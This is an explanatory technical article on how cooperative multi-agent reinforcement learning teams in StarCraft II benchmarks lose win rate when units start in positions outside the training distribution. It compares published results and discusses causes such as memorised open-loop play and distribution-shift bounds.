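# Out-of-distribution initial configurations in multi-agent reinforcement learning

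## What does it mean for starting positions to be out of distribution?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains a group of software agents by trial and error. The agents act together in a simulated world, receive a reward when the task goes well, and gradually change their behaviour to receive more. The rule that places the units at the start of each training episode determines which situations the agents practise. A starting position is out of distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different rule than the one used in training. Teams that win nearly every training episode can lose considerably more often from OOD positions.

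Yu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Coordination through Common Operating Picture Integration*, set up a clear example in the strategy game StarCraft II. One flying scout and ten ground units have to find and destroy a single enemy. The enemy dies only if all ten ground units attack it before time runs out (Sur, Raghavan and colleagues, 2024, *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogenous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). In training, the scout and the enemy always start together in one of the four corners of the map, while the ground units start at random places. In one of the tests, the units, map and rules stay the same, but the scout starts inside a circle in the middle of the map, far from the enemy, so one of the units has to search for it.

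### The model behind the task

The standard model for such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It describes a team whose members each see part of the situation and all share one reward. Written out with its starting rule, it is a list of eight things:

(n, S, A, P, R, O, γ, ρ), with s₀ ~ ρ

Here n is the number of agents, S the set of possible states (each unit's position and condition) and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows state s when the team takes the joint action a. R(s, a) is the shared reward, O determines what each agent observes, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The simulator draws the first state s₀ from the initial-state distribution ρ. This state contains the initial configuration, which is the positions of all friendly and enemy units at step one.

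Many papers, including *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), leave ρ off the list. This does no harm as long as training and testing use the same starting positions. Sur and colleagues include ρ and call it by its military name, the "laydown".

Each agent i follows a policy πⁱ, which turns the agent's own history of observations and actions into probabilities for its next action. Together these policies make up the team policy π. Training searches for a π with a high expected return

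J(π; ρ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ ~ ρ ]

under the training distribution ρ_train. An OOD test takes the finished π, allows no further learning, and runs it under some other distribution ρ_test.

Training usually happens in a simulator, where the learning algorithm has access to the full state. Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) uses this state during training, but during execution each agent has only its own observations and any messages from teammates.

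The usual score is the win rate, the share of test episodes that the team wins. In the StarCraft work, an episode that runs out of time counts as a defeat. Samvelyan and colleagues pause training every 10,000 steps to play 32 test episodes, which differ from training episodes in that the agents stop exploring. In their guidelines, they also tell researchers not to modify the map files. A "test win rate" of 95% under that protocol therefore measures performance only from the starting positions used in training.

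*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Robert Kirk and colleagues, defines the generalisation gap as performance in the training situations minus performance in the test situations. The gap alone can mislead, so readers also need both win rates. For example, a team that moves at random loses in both sets of situations and so has a gap of about zero.

### How QMIX and MAPPO train a team

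Two algorithms recur throughout this literature. QMIX learns a value function for each agent, which scores every action open to that agent given what it has observed and done so far. A mixing network combines these scores into one score for the joint action, using weights that a further network computes from the full state. Sur and colleagues write out the simplest version, a weighted sum:

Q_mix(s, a¹, …, aⁿ) = Σᵢ θᵢ(s) · Q(oⁱ, aⁱ)

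Here oⁱ is what agent i observes and θᵢ(s) is its weight in state s. Training moves the total towards the reward just received plus the estimated total from the next step onwards. The weights cannot be negative, so a higher score for one agent never lowers the team's score. If each agent chooses the action it scores highest, the joint action therefore also has the highest estimated team score. The agents don't need the mixing network after training, and in plain QMIX they don't send each other messages. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by QMIX's inventors, describes the method at length and includes StarCraft experiments.

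MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the action probabilities directly. A central critic, which is a network with access to the full state, estimates how much reward the team can still expect. If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the algorithm makes that action more likely next time, and if it turns out worse, less likely. To prevent sudden collapses the method holds back each update. Write A for how much better the action was than expected, and q for the new probability of the action divided by the old one. MAPPO then maximises the average of

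min( q·A, clip(q, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

which removes any gain from pushing q outside a narrow band around 1. As with QMIX's mixing network, the critic drops out once training ends. Both methods learn from the episodes that the team plays, and every one of those episodes begins with a draw from ρ_train.

### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

Most of the direct evidence on starting positions comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a benchmark introduced by Samvelyan and colleagues. Its 14 scenarios are small StarCraft II battles, without the economy or base-building of the full game. In some, the two sides have identical armies, such as three Stalkers and five Zealots each. Others require a particular tactic. Three Stalkers can beat five Zealots only by "kiting" them, retreating so that the slower Zealots give chase, then turning to shoot. In the corridor scenario, six Zealots have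 to block a narrow passage to survive 24 Zerglings.

A separate agent controls each friendly unit. It observes the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of only those units within a sight range of 9, so it cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one. It can move in four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy within a shooting range of 6. Because the shooting range is shorter than the sight range, units have to move before they can fight.

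The game's built-in AI controls the enemy with hand-written rules, not a learned policy, and orders it to attack at the start of each episode. Each SMAC map also has fixed unit types and initial positions (*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The scouting map is a later addition that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed for *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions via Communication Minimization*. The enemy on that map mostly stays where it is, so the difficulty is finding it and gathering ten units around it.

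### Three ways for a start to be new

The phrase "unseen starting position" covers at least three situations, and papers do not always say which one they mean.

A new starting arrangement drawn from the training distribution is not OOD, however unfamiliar it looks. In the scouting task, the ten ground units start at random places, so practically every episode has an arrangement that never occurred before. The same applies to SMACv2, a successor to SMAC with random starts. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2023) correctly describes the evaluation settings as previously unseen, but they come from the same generator as the training settings.

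**Known configurations in new proportions or combinations.** Suppose a team wins every episode that begins in three of the corners and 60% of those that begin in the fourth. With all four corners equally likely, its win rate is 90%. Now let every test episode begin in the fourth corner, and the win rate is 60%, though the team has met every one of these starts in training and plays exactly as it did before. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

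A starting configuration can also be out of distribution because it combines familiar settings in a new way. Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, crossed 63 enemy scripts with three starting distances between the teams, which gave 189 configurations. On a map 32 units wide, the team centres start 14.8, 21.2 or 27.6 units apart, and each unit's own position varies by up to 1. The researchers trained on some configurations and tested on others, and each individual setting in the test sets also occurs in training, so only the combinations are new.

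**Configurations outside the support.** The support of a distribution is the set of initial configurations it can produce. Training episodes in the scouting task can never begin with the scout in the middle of the map, so the test that starts it there is outside the support of the training distribution.

Whether a configuration is a new combination or outside the training support depends on whether one considers the units' positions separately or together. For example, the scout might start in the north-west corner and the enemy in the south-east. Each unit has often started in that position during training, but the two have never started apart, so the joint configuration has probability zero in training.

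A start outside the training support can be close to the training starts or far from them. Yu and colleagues wrote three tests for this map. In Test 1, the scout starts at a random point in a circle near the enemy's corner, which they describe as close to the training set-up. In Test 2, the scout and the enemy start together, but anywhere on the map. In Test 3, the scout starts in the middle. All three tests use starts that training cannot produce, but they are probably not equally hard.

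Some researchers try to capture how far a test is from training by distinguishing interpolation, where the test values fall within the limits of the training values, from extrapolation, where they fall outside. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this distinction, following Kirk and colleagues, and allows for interpolation along one dimension with extrapolation along another. Test 3 combines the two. It is interpolation in the scout's coordinates, because the middle of the map lies between the corners, but extrapolation in the distance between scout and enemy, which was close to zero in every training start. The second description seems more useful because that distance determines whether anyone knows where the enemy is.

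Whether a starting position is OOD also depends on the training distribution. In the original version of the map by Wang and colleagues, the scout and the enemy start at a random point, so a team trained on that version would find little new in Test 2.

A start can be OOD even when its state is not new. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) studies single agents on tasks that differ only in their starting state, and calls a state reachable if some sequence of actions in the training tasks can lead to it. A scout that starts in a corner can fly to the middle of the map, and the enemy will mostly have stayed put, so training can pass through a state very like the start of Test 3. But the scout acts on its history, and when it starts in the middle, that history lacks the sightings of the enemy it would have made on the way there.

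### What a new placement changes, and what it leaves alone

Changing only the starting positions changes only the initial state distribution ρ in the Dec-POMDP. The map, unit types, weapon damage, sight ranges, reward, time limit and enemy script stay the same, as does the team policy.

The indirect effects can still be large. With a sight range of 9, moving a unit a short way can decide whether its first observation contains an enemy, a teammate or neither. Placement also affects which units meet first and how much of the time limit they spend walking. It changes what the enemy does too, even though the enemy's rules stay the same. In SMAX, a faster reimplementation of SMAC that Kim and colleagues used, the scripted enemy attacks the nearest visible opponent, according to *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026). If a sturdy unit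 and a fragile one swap starting places, the enemy may attack the fragile one first.

This makes it easy to confuse a new placement with a new enemy strategy. Kim and colleagues supply the notation to keep them apart. Let u be the enemy's response and y its script. Written as a sum, the transition function is then

P^y(s′ | s, a) = Σᵤ P(s′ | s, a, u) · P(u | s, y)

The enemy's response depends on the state s and the script y. A new placement changes the states the enemy responds to. A new strategy changes y, so the enemy may respond differently even in a state the team has often encountered. Many experiments change both. Kim and colleagues' smallest test set keeps the starting distance at its training value, and every held-out configuration in their two larger sets uses a script absent from training. A drop in win rate on these sets is therefore evidence about the effect of new opponents,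 or of new opponents and distances together, but not of distance alone.

New teammates are a separate problem. Part of the team policy changes because one or more agents play with partners they did not train with. Research on zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork addresses this case, which is difficult because partners may follow different conventions. In a placement test, the whole team trained together and still shares any conventions it learned, but it may not have one for its new starting positions.

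## How far do win rates fall when units start somewhere else?

Two groups, Yu and colleagues and Sur and colleagues, have directly tested how far win rates fall when units start in positions outside the training distribution. Both groups come mainly from the research institute SRI International and the US Army Research Laboratory. Yu and colleagues report win rates over 20,000 test episodes, and Sur and colleagues over 5,000.

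With that many episodes, luck in the individual battles hardly matters. The standard error of a win rate p over N independent episodes is

√( p(1 − p) / N )

which is at most 0.35 percentage points for 20,000 episodes and 0.71 for 5,000. A drop of five points is therefore real for the particular team that played. A second training run of the same method might still produce a team that behaves differently, and neither paper reports how many training runs its win rates come from.

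### The maps and their new starts

The two papers use four maps in total. One is the scouting map (1o_10b_vs_1r in the game files). In Test 1, the scout starts near the enemy's corner. In Test 2, the scout and the enemy start together anywhere on the map, and in Test 3, the scout starts in the middle.

Only Yu and colleagues use the Reaper map (1o_2r_vs_4r). A flying scout has found four enemy soldiers called Reapers, and the two ground units on its team must reach and kill them. As on the scouting map, only the scout knows at first where the enemy is. In the original version by Wang and colleagues, the scout and the Reapers start at one random point and the ground units at another.

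Both papers use the kiting map (3s_vs_5z), where three Stalkers fight five Zealots. The Stalkers have to keep their distance and spread the damage, but they don't have to search for a hidden enemy.

The Reaper and kiting maps also have three tests each. Yu and colleagues define the starting positions for these tests in a diagram that shows whether units appear together at one point or at separate random points within a region. They describe only the scouting map's starting positions in words, so it is harder to judge how much the other tests differ from training.

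Sur and colleagues add TigerClaw, a StarCraft II version of a combat scenario that army experts developed at Fort Moore in Georgia. Five friendly units, including tanks, mortars and aircraft, face six enemy units that follow fixed rules. The terrain is divided by a dry riverbed with only four usable crossings. The friendly side wins by killing 80% of the enemy force. In training, the friendly units start at random places in a region from which they defend all the crossings. One test moves their starting positions to the southern crossing, and the other moves them further north.

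Sur and colleagues move the friendly force on TigerClaw, although they present these results as resilience to a change in the enemy laydown. Tests 1 and 3 on the scouting map also move a friendly unit, the scout. The results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when only the enemy starts somewhere new. The southern TigerClaw start may also be inside the training support, because the training region covers all the crossings. If so, the test would mostly change how often the team starts in the south.

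### From no loss to total loss

Five of the methods in these papers work without being given the simulator's state during play. Plain QMIX has no communication. In QMIX with attention, each agent also receives its teammates' observations, and a network learns how much weight to give each of them. TarMAC agents learn what to send. They attach a signature to each message, which helps the receivers decide how relevant it is. NDQ, the method of Wang and colleagues, trains agents to send as little as possible while keeping the messages informative. MASIA agents combine the observations they receive into an estimate of the full state. (Both papers also test a method of their own, which gives each agent a common operating picture and usually loses less.)

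The table gives win rates as rounded percentages. The number before each arrow is the training win rate, and the numbers after it are the win rates in Tests 1, 2 and 3 (TigerClaw has only two tests). Rows marked 2023 come from Yu and colleagues, and rows marked 2024 come from Sur and colleagues.

| Map | QMIX | QMIX with attention | TarMAC | NDQ | MASIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting, 2023 | 63 → 60, 38, 28 | 95 → 74, 35, 43 | 91 → 78, 31, 19 | 89 → 69, 19, 0.3 | 86 → 69, 36, 16 |
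| Scouting, 2024 | 47 → 45, 29, 40 | 98 → 96, 56, 25 | 62 → 60, 39, 20 | 89 → 85, 35, 34 | 95 → 87, 47, 41 |
| Reaper, 2023 | 51 → 47, 23, 12 | 86 → 46, 18, 8 | 76 → 49, 21, 4 | 80 → 43, 22, 9 | 83 → 45, 22, 13 |
| Kiting, 2023 | 100 → 63, 94, 89 | 100 → 0, 97, 80 | 95 → 0, 24, 51 | 94 → 0.1, 81, 19 | 0 → 0, 0, 0 |
| Kiting, 2024 | 100 → 87, 75, 91 | 99 → 85, 94, 80 | 92 → 62, 93, 46 | 64 → 20, 40, 39 | 0 → 0, 0, 0 |
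| TigerClaw, 2024 | 88 → 84, 73 | 88 → 89, 71 | 82 → 76, 77 | 76 → 77, 72 | 71 → 73, 71 |

In the worst cases, win rates fall to zero or close to it. On Test 1 of the kiting map, Yu and colleagues' attention team falls from 99.9% to 0.00% and TarMAC from 94.6% to 0.00%. On Test 3 of the scouting map, NDQ falls from 88.9% to 0.32%. The kiting start is winnable, since plain QMIX still wins 63.0% of the time on the same test, down from 99.8%.

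Yu and colleagues also report the average return, which shows that teams with win rates near zero can fail in quite different ways. The usual StarCraft reward consists of the damage done to the enemy, with bonuses for kills and for winning. In Test 1 of the kiting map, the attention team's return drops from 22.62 in training to 0.01, so it hardly damaged the Zealots. Its Stalkers may have died before they could shoot, or they may have stayed away until time ran out. NDQ wins almost as rarely, at 0.13%, but has a return of 6.10, so it did fight and lost.

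The same attention team wins 97.3% in Test 2 and 80.0% in Test 3. The map and opponents are the same in all three tests, yet the team wins nearly as often as in training from one new start and almost never from another. Its average over the three tests is 59%, which isn't close to its win rate in any of them.

Win rates fall least on TigerClaw. Plain QMIX goes from 0.88 with the training starts to 0.84 and 0.73 in the two tests with new starts, and MASIA goes from 0.71 to 0.73 and 0.71. MASIA's slight rise is about two standard errors, so it is better read as no change. The attention team has the largest loss on this map, falling 17 points to 0.71 in one test. The losses may be small because the new starts are close to the training starts, or because the enemy, which plays by the same rules as before, is easy to fight from anywhere.

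MASIA never learned to win on the kiting map during training in either paper, so its win rates of zero there show no effect of the new positions and don't count as collapses.

### Why the training score is a poor guide

On the Reaper map, the four methods that exchange information win between 76% and 86% of training episodes, while plain QMIX wins 51%. In Test 1, all five methods win between 43% and 49%, so the advantage of at least 25 points that communication gave in training disappears. In Test 2, plain QMIX has the highest win rate of the five by a small margin.

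Plain QMIX loses fewer points than the others partly because it won less often in training, so the size of its drop makes it look better than it is. But its test win rates are also relatively high. On the scouting map, plain QMIX has the lowest training win rate of the five teams in both papers, yet it comes second in Test 3 in both, with 28% to the attention team's 43% in 2023 and 40% to MASIA's 41% in 2024. Training score was an especially poor guide to choosing a team in 2024, when the attention team had the best training score, at 98%, but won only 25% of Test 3.

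The training score is a better predictor when units start near their training positions. In Sur and colleagues' Test 1 on the scouting map, all five methods rank in the same order as in training and lose between two and eight points. That order no longer holds in Test 3, which suggests that a good score in an easy placement test is weak evidence of how a method will do in harder ones.

Yu and colleagues ran another experiment that bears on this, although they had a different purpose. They trained plain QMIX on the scouting map with six different sight ranges and then ran the same three tests:

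| Sight range | Training | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.3% | 38.1% | 24.5% | 31.8% |
| 10 | 63.0% | 64.3% | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| 15 | 66.7% | 61.1% | 51.7% | 35.1% |
| 20 | 72.2% | 70.7% | 51.9% | 9.0% |
| 25 | 95.1% | 91.5% | 52.9% | 20.7% |
| 30 | 98.9% | 94.3% | 67.7% | 48.5% |

They conclude that seeing further improves generalisation to new starts. The Test 2 results support this, as do the Test 1 results apart from one small dip. The Test 3 results don't, since the team with a sight range of 20 wins 9.0% of games and the team with a sight range of 5 wins 31.8%. The training win rate rises at every step of the table, while the Test 3 win rate rises, falls and rises again.

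A single average can hide all of this. Sur and colleagues calculate one win rate per method over all maps and starting positions, and TarMAC ranks second with 0.645. This average includes the three training win rates, and without them TarMAC's falls to 0.59. The ranking also covers only methods that learn to communicate. By the same calculation, plain QMIX reaches 0.69 and QMIX with attention 0.80, both higher than TarMAC.

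### Two papers, one map, different results

The most dramatic result in Yu and colleagues' 2023 paper was their attention team's win rate of zero on Test 1 of the kiting map. A year later, Sur and colleagues reported 0.85 for their own attention team on the same test. They also reported 0.62 for TarMAC, compared with zero in the 2023 paper, and 0.87 for plain QMIX, compared with 0.63.

The later results are better for some methods and worse for others. In Test 2 of the same map, TarMAC rises from 24% to 93%, but plain QMIX falls from 94% to 75% and NDQ from 81% to 40%. Both papers give results for 27 combinations of method and test on the two maps they share, excluding MASIA on the kiting map. Their results differ by an average of 22 percentage points, and luck in the test episodes would explain less than one point of that.

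Different test maps are a possible explanation, but not the most likely one. Sur and colleagues refer readers to the 2023 paper for details of the scouting and kiting tests, so they presumably used the same starting positions, although neither paper confirms that the map files are identical. In both papers, a version of QMIX with information about the simulator's state wins practically every training episode but only 16% and 11% of episodes in Test 1 of the kiting map, which also suggests that the map is the same.

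The attention baselines do differ. In the 2023 version, each agent receives its teammates' observations and actions. In the 2024 version, the message contains all agents' raw observations, and the network processes them with cross-attention, which relates one set of inputs to another. Yu and colleagues describe theirs as a counterpart to the self-attention in their own method, which relates the messages to one another. This could matter a lot for a team that has to act on those messages from an unfamiliar start, but it can't explain the differences for plain QMIX, which has no messages. Sur and colleagues also extended the software to let units read their own coordinates by GPS, which may have changed what their agents learned.

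TarMAC wins 91% of training episodes on the scouting map in 2023 and 62% in 2024, and NDQ wins 94% on the kiting map in 2023 and 64% in 2024. These gaps were there before any test began, so a change in the test maps can't have caused them. The teams that the two groups trained were different, even though they had the same names.

Two training runs of the same method may differ widely in how well they handle new starting positions. In the sight-range experiment, QMIX with a range of 10 wins 63.0% in training and 51.2% in Test 3. In the main comparison, where Yu and colleagues set the field of view to 9, it wins 62.6% in training but only 27.8% in Test 3. One extra unit of sight seems unlikely to explain the 23-point difference in Test 3, since it made almost no difference in training. More plausibly, the two teams happened to learn different habits that worked equally well from the corners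 but not from the middle. Without repeated runs, this remains a guess.

If it is right, the 2023 collapses show that an attention team with a near-perfect training record can lose practically every episode from a new start, but they don't show how often this happens. It could happen to one in two such teams or one in fifty. The same caution applies to the good results, so Sur and colleagues' 0.85 doesn't show that QMIX with attention is safe in Test 1.

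The comparison casts less doubt on the broader finding. In both papers, all four methods that exchange information lose 42 to 89 points in Test 3 of the scouting map and far fewer in Test 1. The papers differ mostly in which methods lose points and how many, and they differ most on the kiting map.

### Other measurements since 2025

Ordinary StarCraft scores don't measure how far win rates fall when units start somewhere else, because they come from only "marginally perturbed initial positions", according to *Trajectory-Class-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Newer experiments in other simulations often vary the starts more widely, but use the same variation for training and testing.

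The closest recent figures come from Kim and colleagues, who combined enemy scripts with starting distances. They trained eight runs for each of five battles, so one lucky or unlucky team affects their averages much less. In the smallest set, where only the scripts are new and the distance stays the same, MAPPO's win rate falls from 75.7% to 66.5% and QMIX's from 63.7% to 61.5%. In the medium set, with ten training and five test configurations, MAPPO falls from 53.7% to 19.7% and QMIX from 58.3% to 16.8%. Results are similar in the largest set, with 30 training and ten test configurations, where MAPPO falls from 53.5% to 17.2% and QMIX from 52.2% to 23.4%.

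The two larger sets change the scripts as well as the starting distances, so their bigger drops in win rate can't be attributed to placement alone. Their test opponents are probably harder to beat, because every test enemy shoots, while one of the ten medium training configurations and five of the 30 large ones have enemies that don't. The shortest starting distance occurs in 27% of the large set's training configurations and 60% of its test configurations.

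*Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger StarCraft II map with two halves connected by two bridges. Five friendly soldiers can win by reaching a beacon or by killing the enemy. The starting regions of both groups and the beacon vary between episodes. Nine variants combine three enemy army sizes with three layouts, in which the beacon is nearer, the enemy is nearer, or both are about equally far away. MAPPO and QMIX learned most when the beacon was nearer. With the other layouts, win rates stayed low and most of the final test episodes timed out.

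Those results measure difficulty rather than the effect of a shift, because each team trained on the variant it was tested on. They show that starting positions can determine whether a team learns to win at all. In the SRI results, too, a lower win rate from a new position may partly mean that the position is harder, even for a team that has practised it. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Sur and colleagues report teams that trained on the test starts, so their drops in win rate combine the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity.

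Work on physical pursuit uses a narrower set of starts. In *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit Using Predictive Spatio-Temporal Observation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a team of drones chases another drone around obstacles in a circular arena with a radius of 9 metres. The evader starts at a random place, but the pursuers always start 3.5 metres behind it, all facing the same way. The team succeeds if one pursuer gets within 1.4 metres of the evader in 30 seconds or less. Because the pursuers always start behind the evader, the results don't show how well they would do if they started in front of it or on opposite sides of it.

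*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) trains teams of aircraft against a changing pool of opponent policies, the first of which is a hand-written expert. This is mainly a way to prepare the teams for new opponents rather than new starting positions.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) isolates the effect of starting position, but only for a single agent. The agent has to reach a target on a grid while avoiding obstacles. It first starts on the bottom side and later on the right side, while the target and obstacles stay where they are. Changes to the obstacles' movement, the rewards and the agent's observations are tested separately. Because the agent has no teammates, the test can't show whether a new start disrupts coordination.

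## Why does a team that wins in training fail from a new start?

A team can fail from a new start for at least three reasons. It may have learned a sequence of actions that works only from its usual start. It may use its observations well but lack practice in the situations that follow from the new start. Or each agent may play only slightly worse, but the task requires every agent to act correctly. More than one reason can apply to the same team, and researchers have tested only parts of each explanation directly.

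### Memorised play

The original SMAC maps have almost fixed starts, so Ellis and colleagues asked whether a team could win without using its observations. In theory it can, if the first state is always the same and the game contains no randomness. If each agent also follows a fixed rule with no random choices, the first state determines the first joint action, which determines the second state, and so on until the end of the episode. At step 20, for example, agent 3 always observes the same thing and takes the same action. A table that lists one action for each agent and time step would therefore produce exactly the same episode and reward.

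This is true of the best policy too, so under these conditions at least one optimal policy is open-loop. An open-loop policy receives only the time step and the agent's identity, and replays a learned action sequence. A closed-loop policy chooses actions based on what the agent observes. Both can earn the same reward in training, so the reward does not favour the closed-loop one. The difference appears only when the start changes. A Stalker whose open-loop policy is to walk east for six steps and then retreat will do so wherever the Zealots are.

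StarCraft battles contain some randomness. To test how much it matters, Ellis and colleagues trained two versions each of MAPPO and QMIX on the original maps. The closed-loop version received the usual observations plus the time step. The open-loop version received only the time step and the agent's identity, although the learning algorithm still used the full state during training, as in ordinary CTDE. They trained for 10 million steps with three seeds, and ran open-loop QMIX only on maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

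Open-loop MAPPO did as well as normal, closed-loop MAPPO on four maps. Three of these have identical armies of Stalkers and Zealots on each side, one with a Colossus added to both, and the fourth has two swarms of Zerglings and Banelings. Closed-loop MAPPO was clearly better on the maps with 8 Marines against 9 and 27 against 30, but open-loop MAPPO still won often. On the map with two Colossi against 64 Zerglings, open-loop MAPPO learned nothing, but open-loop QMIX did well.

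Neither method learned a good open-loop policy on four maps:

- the corridor, where six Zealots face 24 Zerglings
- three Stalkers and five Zealots against three Stalkers and six Zealots
- six Hydralisks against eight Zealots
- five Marines against six

The friendly side is outnumbered on all four maps, and also on several maps where open-loop play worked, so being outnumbered can't be the whole explanation.

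The open-loop agents still had some information about the enemy. SMAC gives each agent a list of the actions it can currently take, and Ellis and colleagues left this list in place. The list includes an attack on an enemy only when that enemy is within shooting range. An agent can therefore give attacks a high probability and keep walking until one appears on the list, which is a simple way of reacting to the enemy. The experiment shows only that a team can win many of these maps with very little information about the battle.

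Ellis and colleagues also tested how much the values learned by normal QMIX teams depend on the observations. For each map, they recorded 8,192 episodes for training and 4,096 for evaluation from each of three trained teams. They then trained a new network of the same design to predict the original team's joint values. In one version, they set every observation and state feature to zero. The network can still count time steps because it has a memory, but it has no other information about how the battle is going.

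The table gives the typical prediction error (root mean square) as a percentage of the mean value. Even the network with all the features makes some errors, so the two error columns need to be compared.

| Map | Open-loop play | Error with all features | Error with no features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Marines v 6 Marines | fails | 14% | 21% |
| 6 Hydralisks v 8 Zealots | fails | 5.2% | 12% |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots v 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | fails | 4.1% | 8.7% |
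| Mixed Terran armies (MMM2) | works with QMIX | 3.8% | 8% |
| Corridor | fails | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| 2 Colossi v 64 Zerglings | works with QMIX | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| 8 Marines v 9 Marines | works, but clearly worse | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| 27 Marines v 30 Marines | works, but clearly worse | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| 3 Stalkers v 5 Zealots (kiting) | not plotted | 2.5% | 3.7% |

On seven of the nine maps, the time step alone is enough to predict the values with an error below 10%, but it isn't always enough to play well. In the corridor, the error is only 7.8%, yet open-loop play fails completely. This is probably because the value measures how much reward the team can still expect, which follows much the same curve in every episode that the team wins. Choosing between two actions depends on much smaller differences, and a network can predict the overall curve well without capturing them.

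The kiting map has the lowest error. On the same map, Yu and colleagues' attention team lost every episode from one of the new starts, as a team would if it had learned to replay a fixed sequence of actions. The match is suggestive, but the two results come from different teams in different studies.

On the SMACv2 maps, where both starting positions and unit types vary, the open-loop team never learned a good policy, even on maps that MAPPO and QMIX often won. The prediction error without features rose to between 18% and 33% on the three maps with five units a side. When Ellis and colleagues removed only the random starts from these three maps, MAPPO's win rate rose to nearly 100%. Each team in that comparison trained on the version it played, so the result shows that varied starts are harder to learn but doesn't show how a team reacts when it meets them for the first time.

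These experiments show that open-loop play can win, but not that normally trained teams play this way. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2026) provides some evidence about ordinary teams. Agents were trained with and without memory in 37 scenarios from several benchmarks, using ten training seeds. Memory improved the results in only 16 scenarios, but these included all nine SMAX versions of the original SMAC maps. This result is consistent both with memorised play and with play that responds to observations, because an agent can use memory either to count time steps, which it needs to do to replay a sequence, or to combine what it has observed over time.

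Ignoring observations can even be an advantage when they are noisy. When Tessera and colleagues added random noise to what trained agents observed in two simple navigation tasks, the agents whose actions depended more on their observations lost more of their score. A team that replays a sequence of actions is similarly hard to disturb with strange observations as long as the same actions still work, but they often don't work from a new starting position.

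Replaying a fixed sequence of moves can't explain the losses on the scouting map. The enemy starts in any of the four corners and the ground units start at random places, so no fixed sequence would regularly bring all ten units to the right corner. Several methods still win around 90% of training episodes or more, so their agents must be using observations or messages. They might have learned a separate routine for each corner, with none for an enemy that no agent has seen. Neither Ellis and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested for this weaker kind of memorisation. Neither group ran open-loop teams from new starts either, so the link between memorised play and the measured losses remains an inference.

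### Too little practice from the new start

A fixed start gives the narrowest training distribution. Even a team that uses its observations can fail from a new start, because it learns only from the episodes it plays.

Let V(s) be the return that the finished team can expect when an episode begins in state s. Nothing has happened before the first step, so the agents have no history yet, and V depends only on the team policy and the first state. To get the expected return over all episodes, one averages V over the possible first states:

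J(ρ) = E[ V(s₀) ], with s₀ ~ ρ

or, for a finite set of starts,

J(ρ) = Σₛ ρ(s) · V(s)

If a win earns a reward of 1 and any other outcome earns 0, with no discounting, V(s) is the probability of winning from start s and J(ρ) is the win rate. Once a team has finished training, V(s) is fixed for every start, and changing the initial-state distribution changes only how much each start counts in the average.

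Suppose that a team wins 99% of episodes from start A and 30% from start B. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) If 90% of episodes begin in A, the win rate is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.921

If 90% begin in B instead, it is

0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.369

The win rate fell from 92.1% to 36.9%. The training score did little to predict this drop, because winning every game from B would have raised that score by only seven points.

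Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a basic problem with training on the average return. The average hardly changes when the agent improves in unlikely states, even if the agent needs those improvements to play well. If training episodes never begin from a particular configuration, the team's win rate from that start has no direct effect on the average, so training can leave it at any level.

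The fall in the example also has an upper limit, which follows from subtracting one average from the other:

J(test) − J(train) = Σₛ [ ρ_test(s) − ρ_train(s) ] · V(s)

Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so any weight that one start loses must go to other starts. The total weight that moves is called the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σₛ | ρ_test(s) − ρ_train(s) |

In the worst case, all of this weight moves from the start with the highest value to the start with the lowest. The change in the average can therefore be no larger than

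| J(test) − J(train) | ≤ (V_max − V_min) × TV

In the example, 80% of the episodes move from A to B, so TV is 0.8. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so any team's win rate would fall by at most 0.8. If the win rates from both starts are known, the limit becomes (0.99 − 0.30) × 0.8 = 0.552, which is exactly the fall that occurs.

The bound is useful only when the training and test distributions overlap. If no training start can occur in the test, TV is 1 and the bound is V_max − V_min, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The team might then lose none of its wins or all of them, and its training win rate doesn't help predict which.

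Total variation distance also does not measure how far the units' starting positions have shifted. On the scouting map, it is 1 both when the scout starts near the enemy's corner and when it starts in the middle of the map, although the teams lost far more in the second case. A bound based on physical distance would require the win rate to change gradually as the starting positions shift. That is doubtful in StarCraft, where one step can bring an enemy into or out of view.

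### What policy-gradient theory adds

The bound above compares a team's performance from two sets of starts. Kakade and Langford instead compare the trained policy with the best possible policy when both begin from the test starts, which accounts for how hard those starts are.

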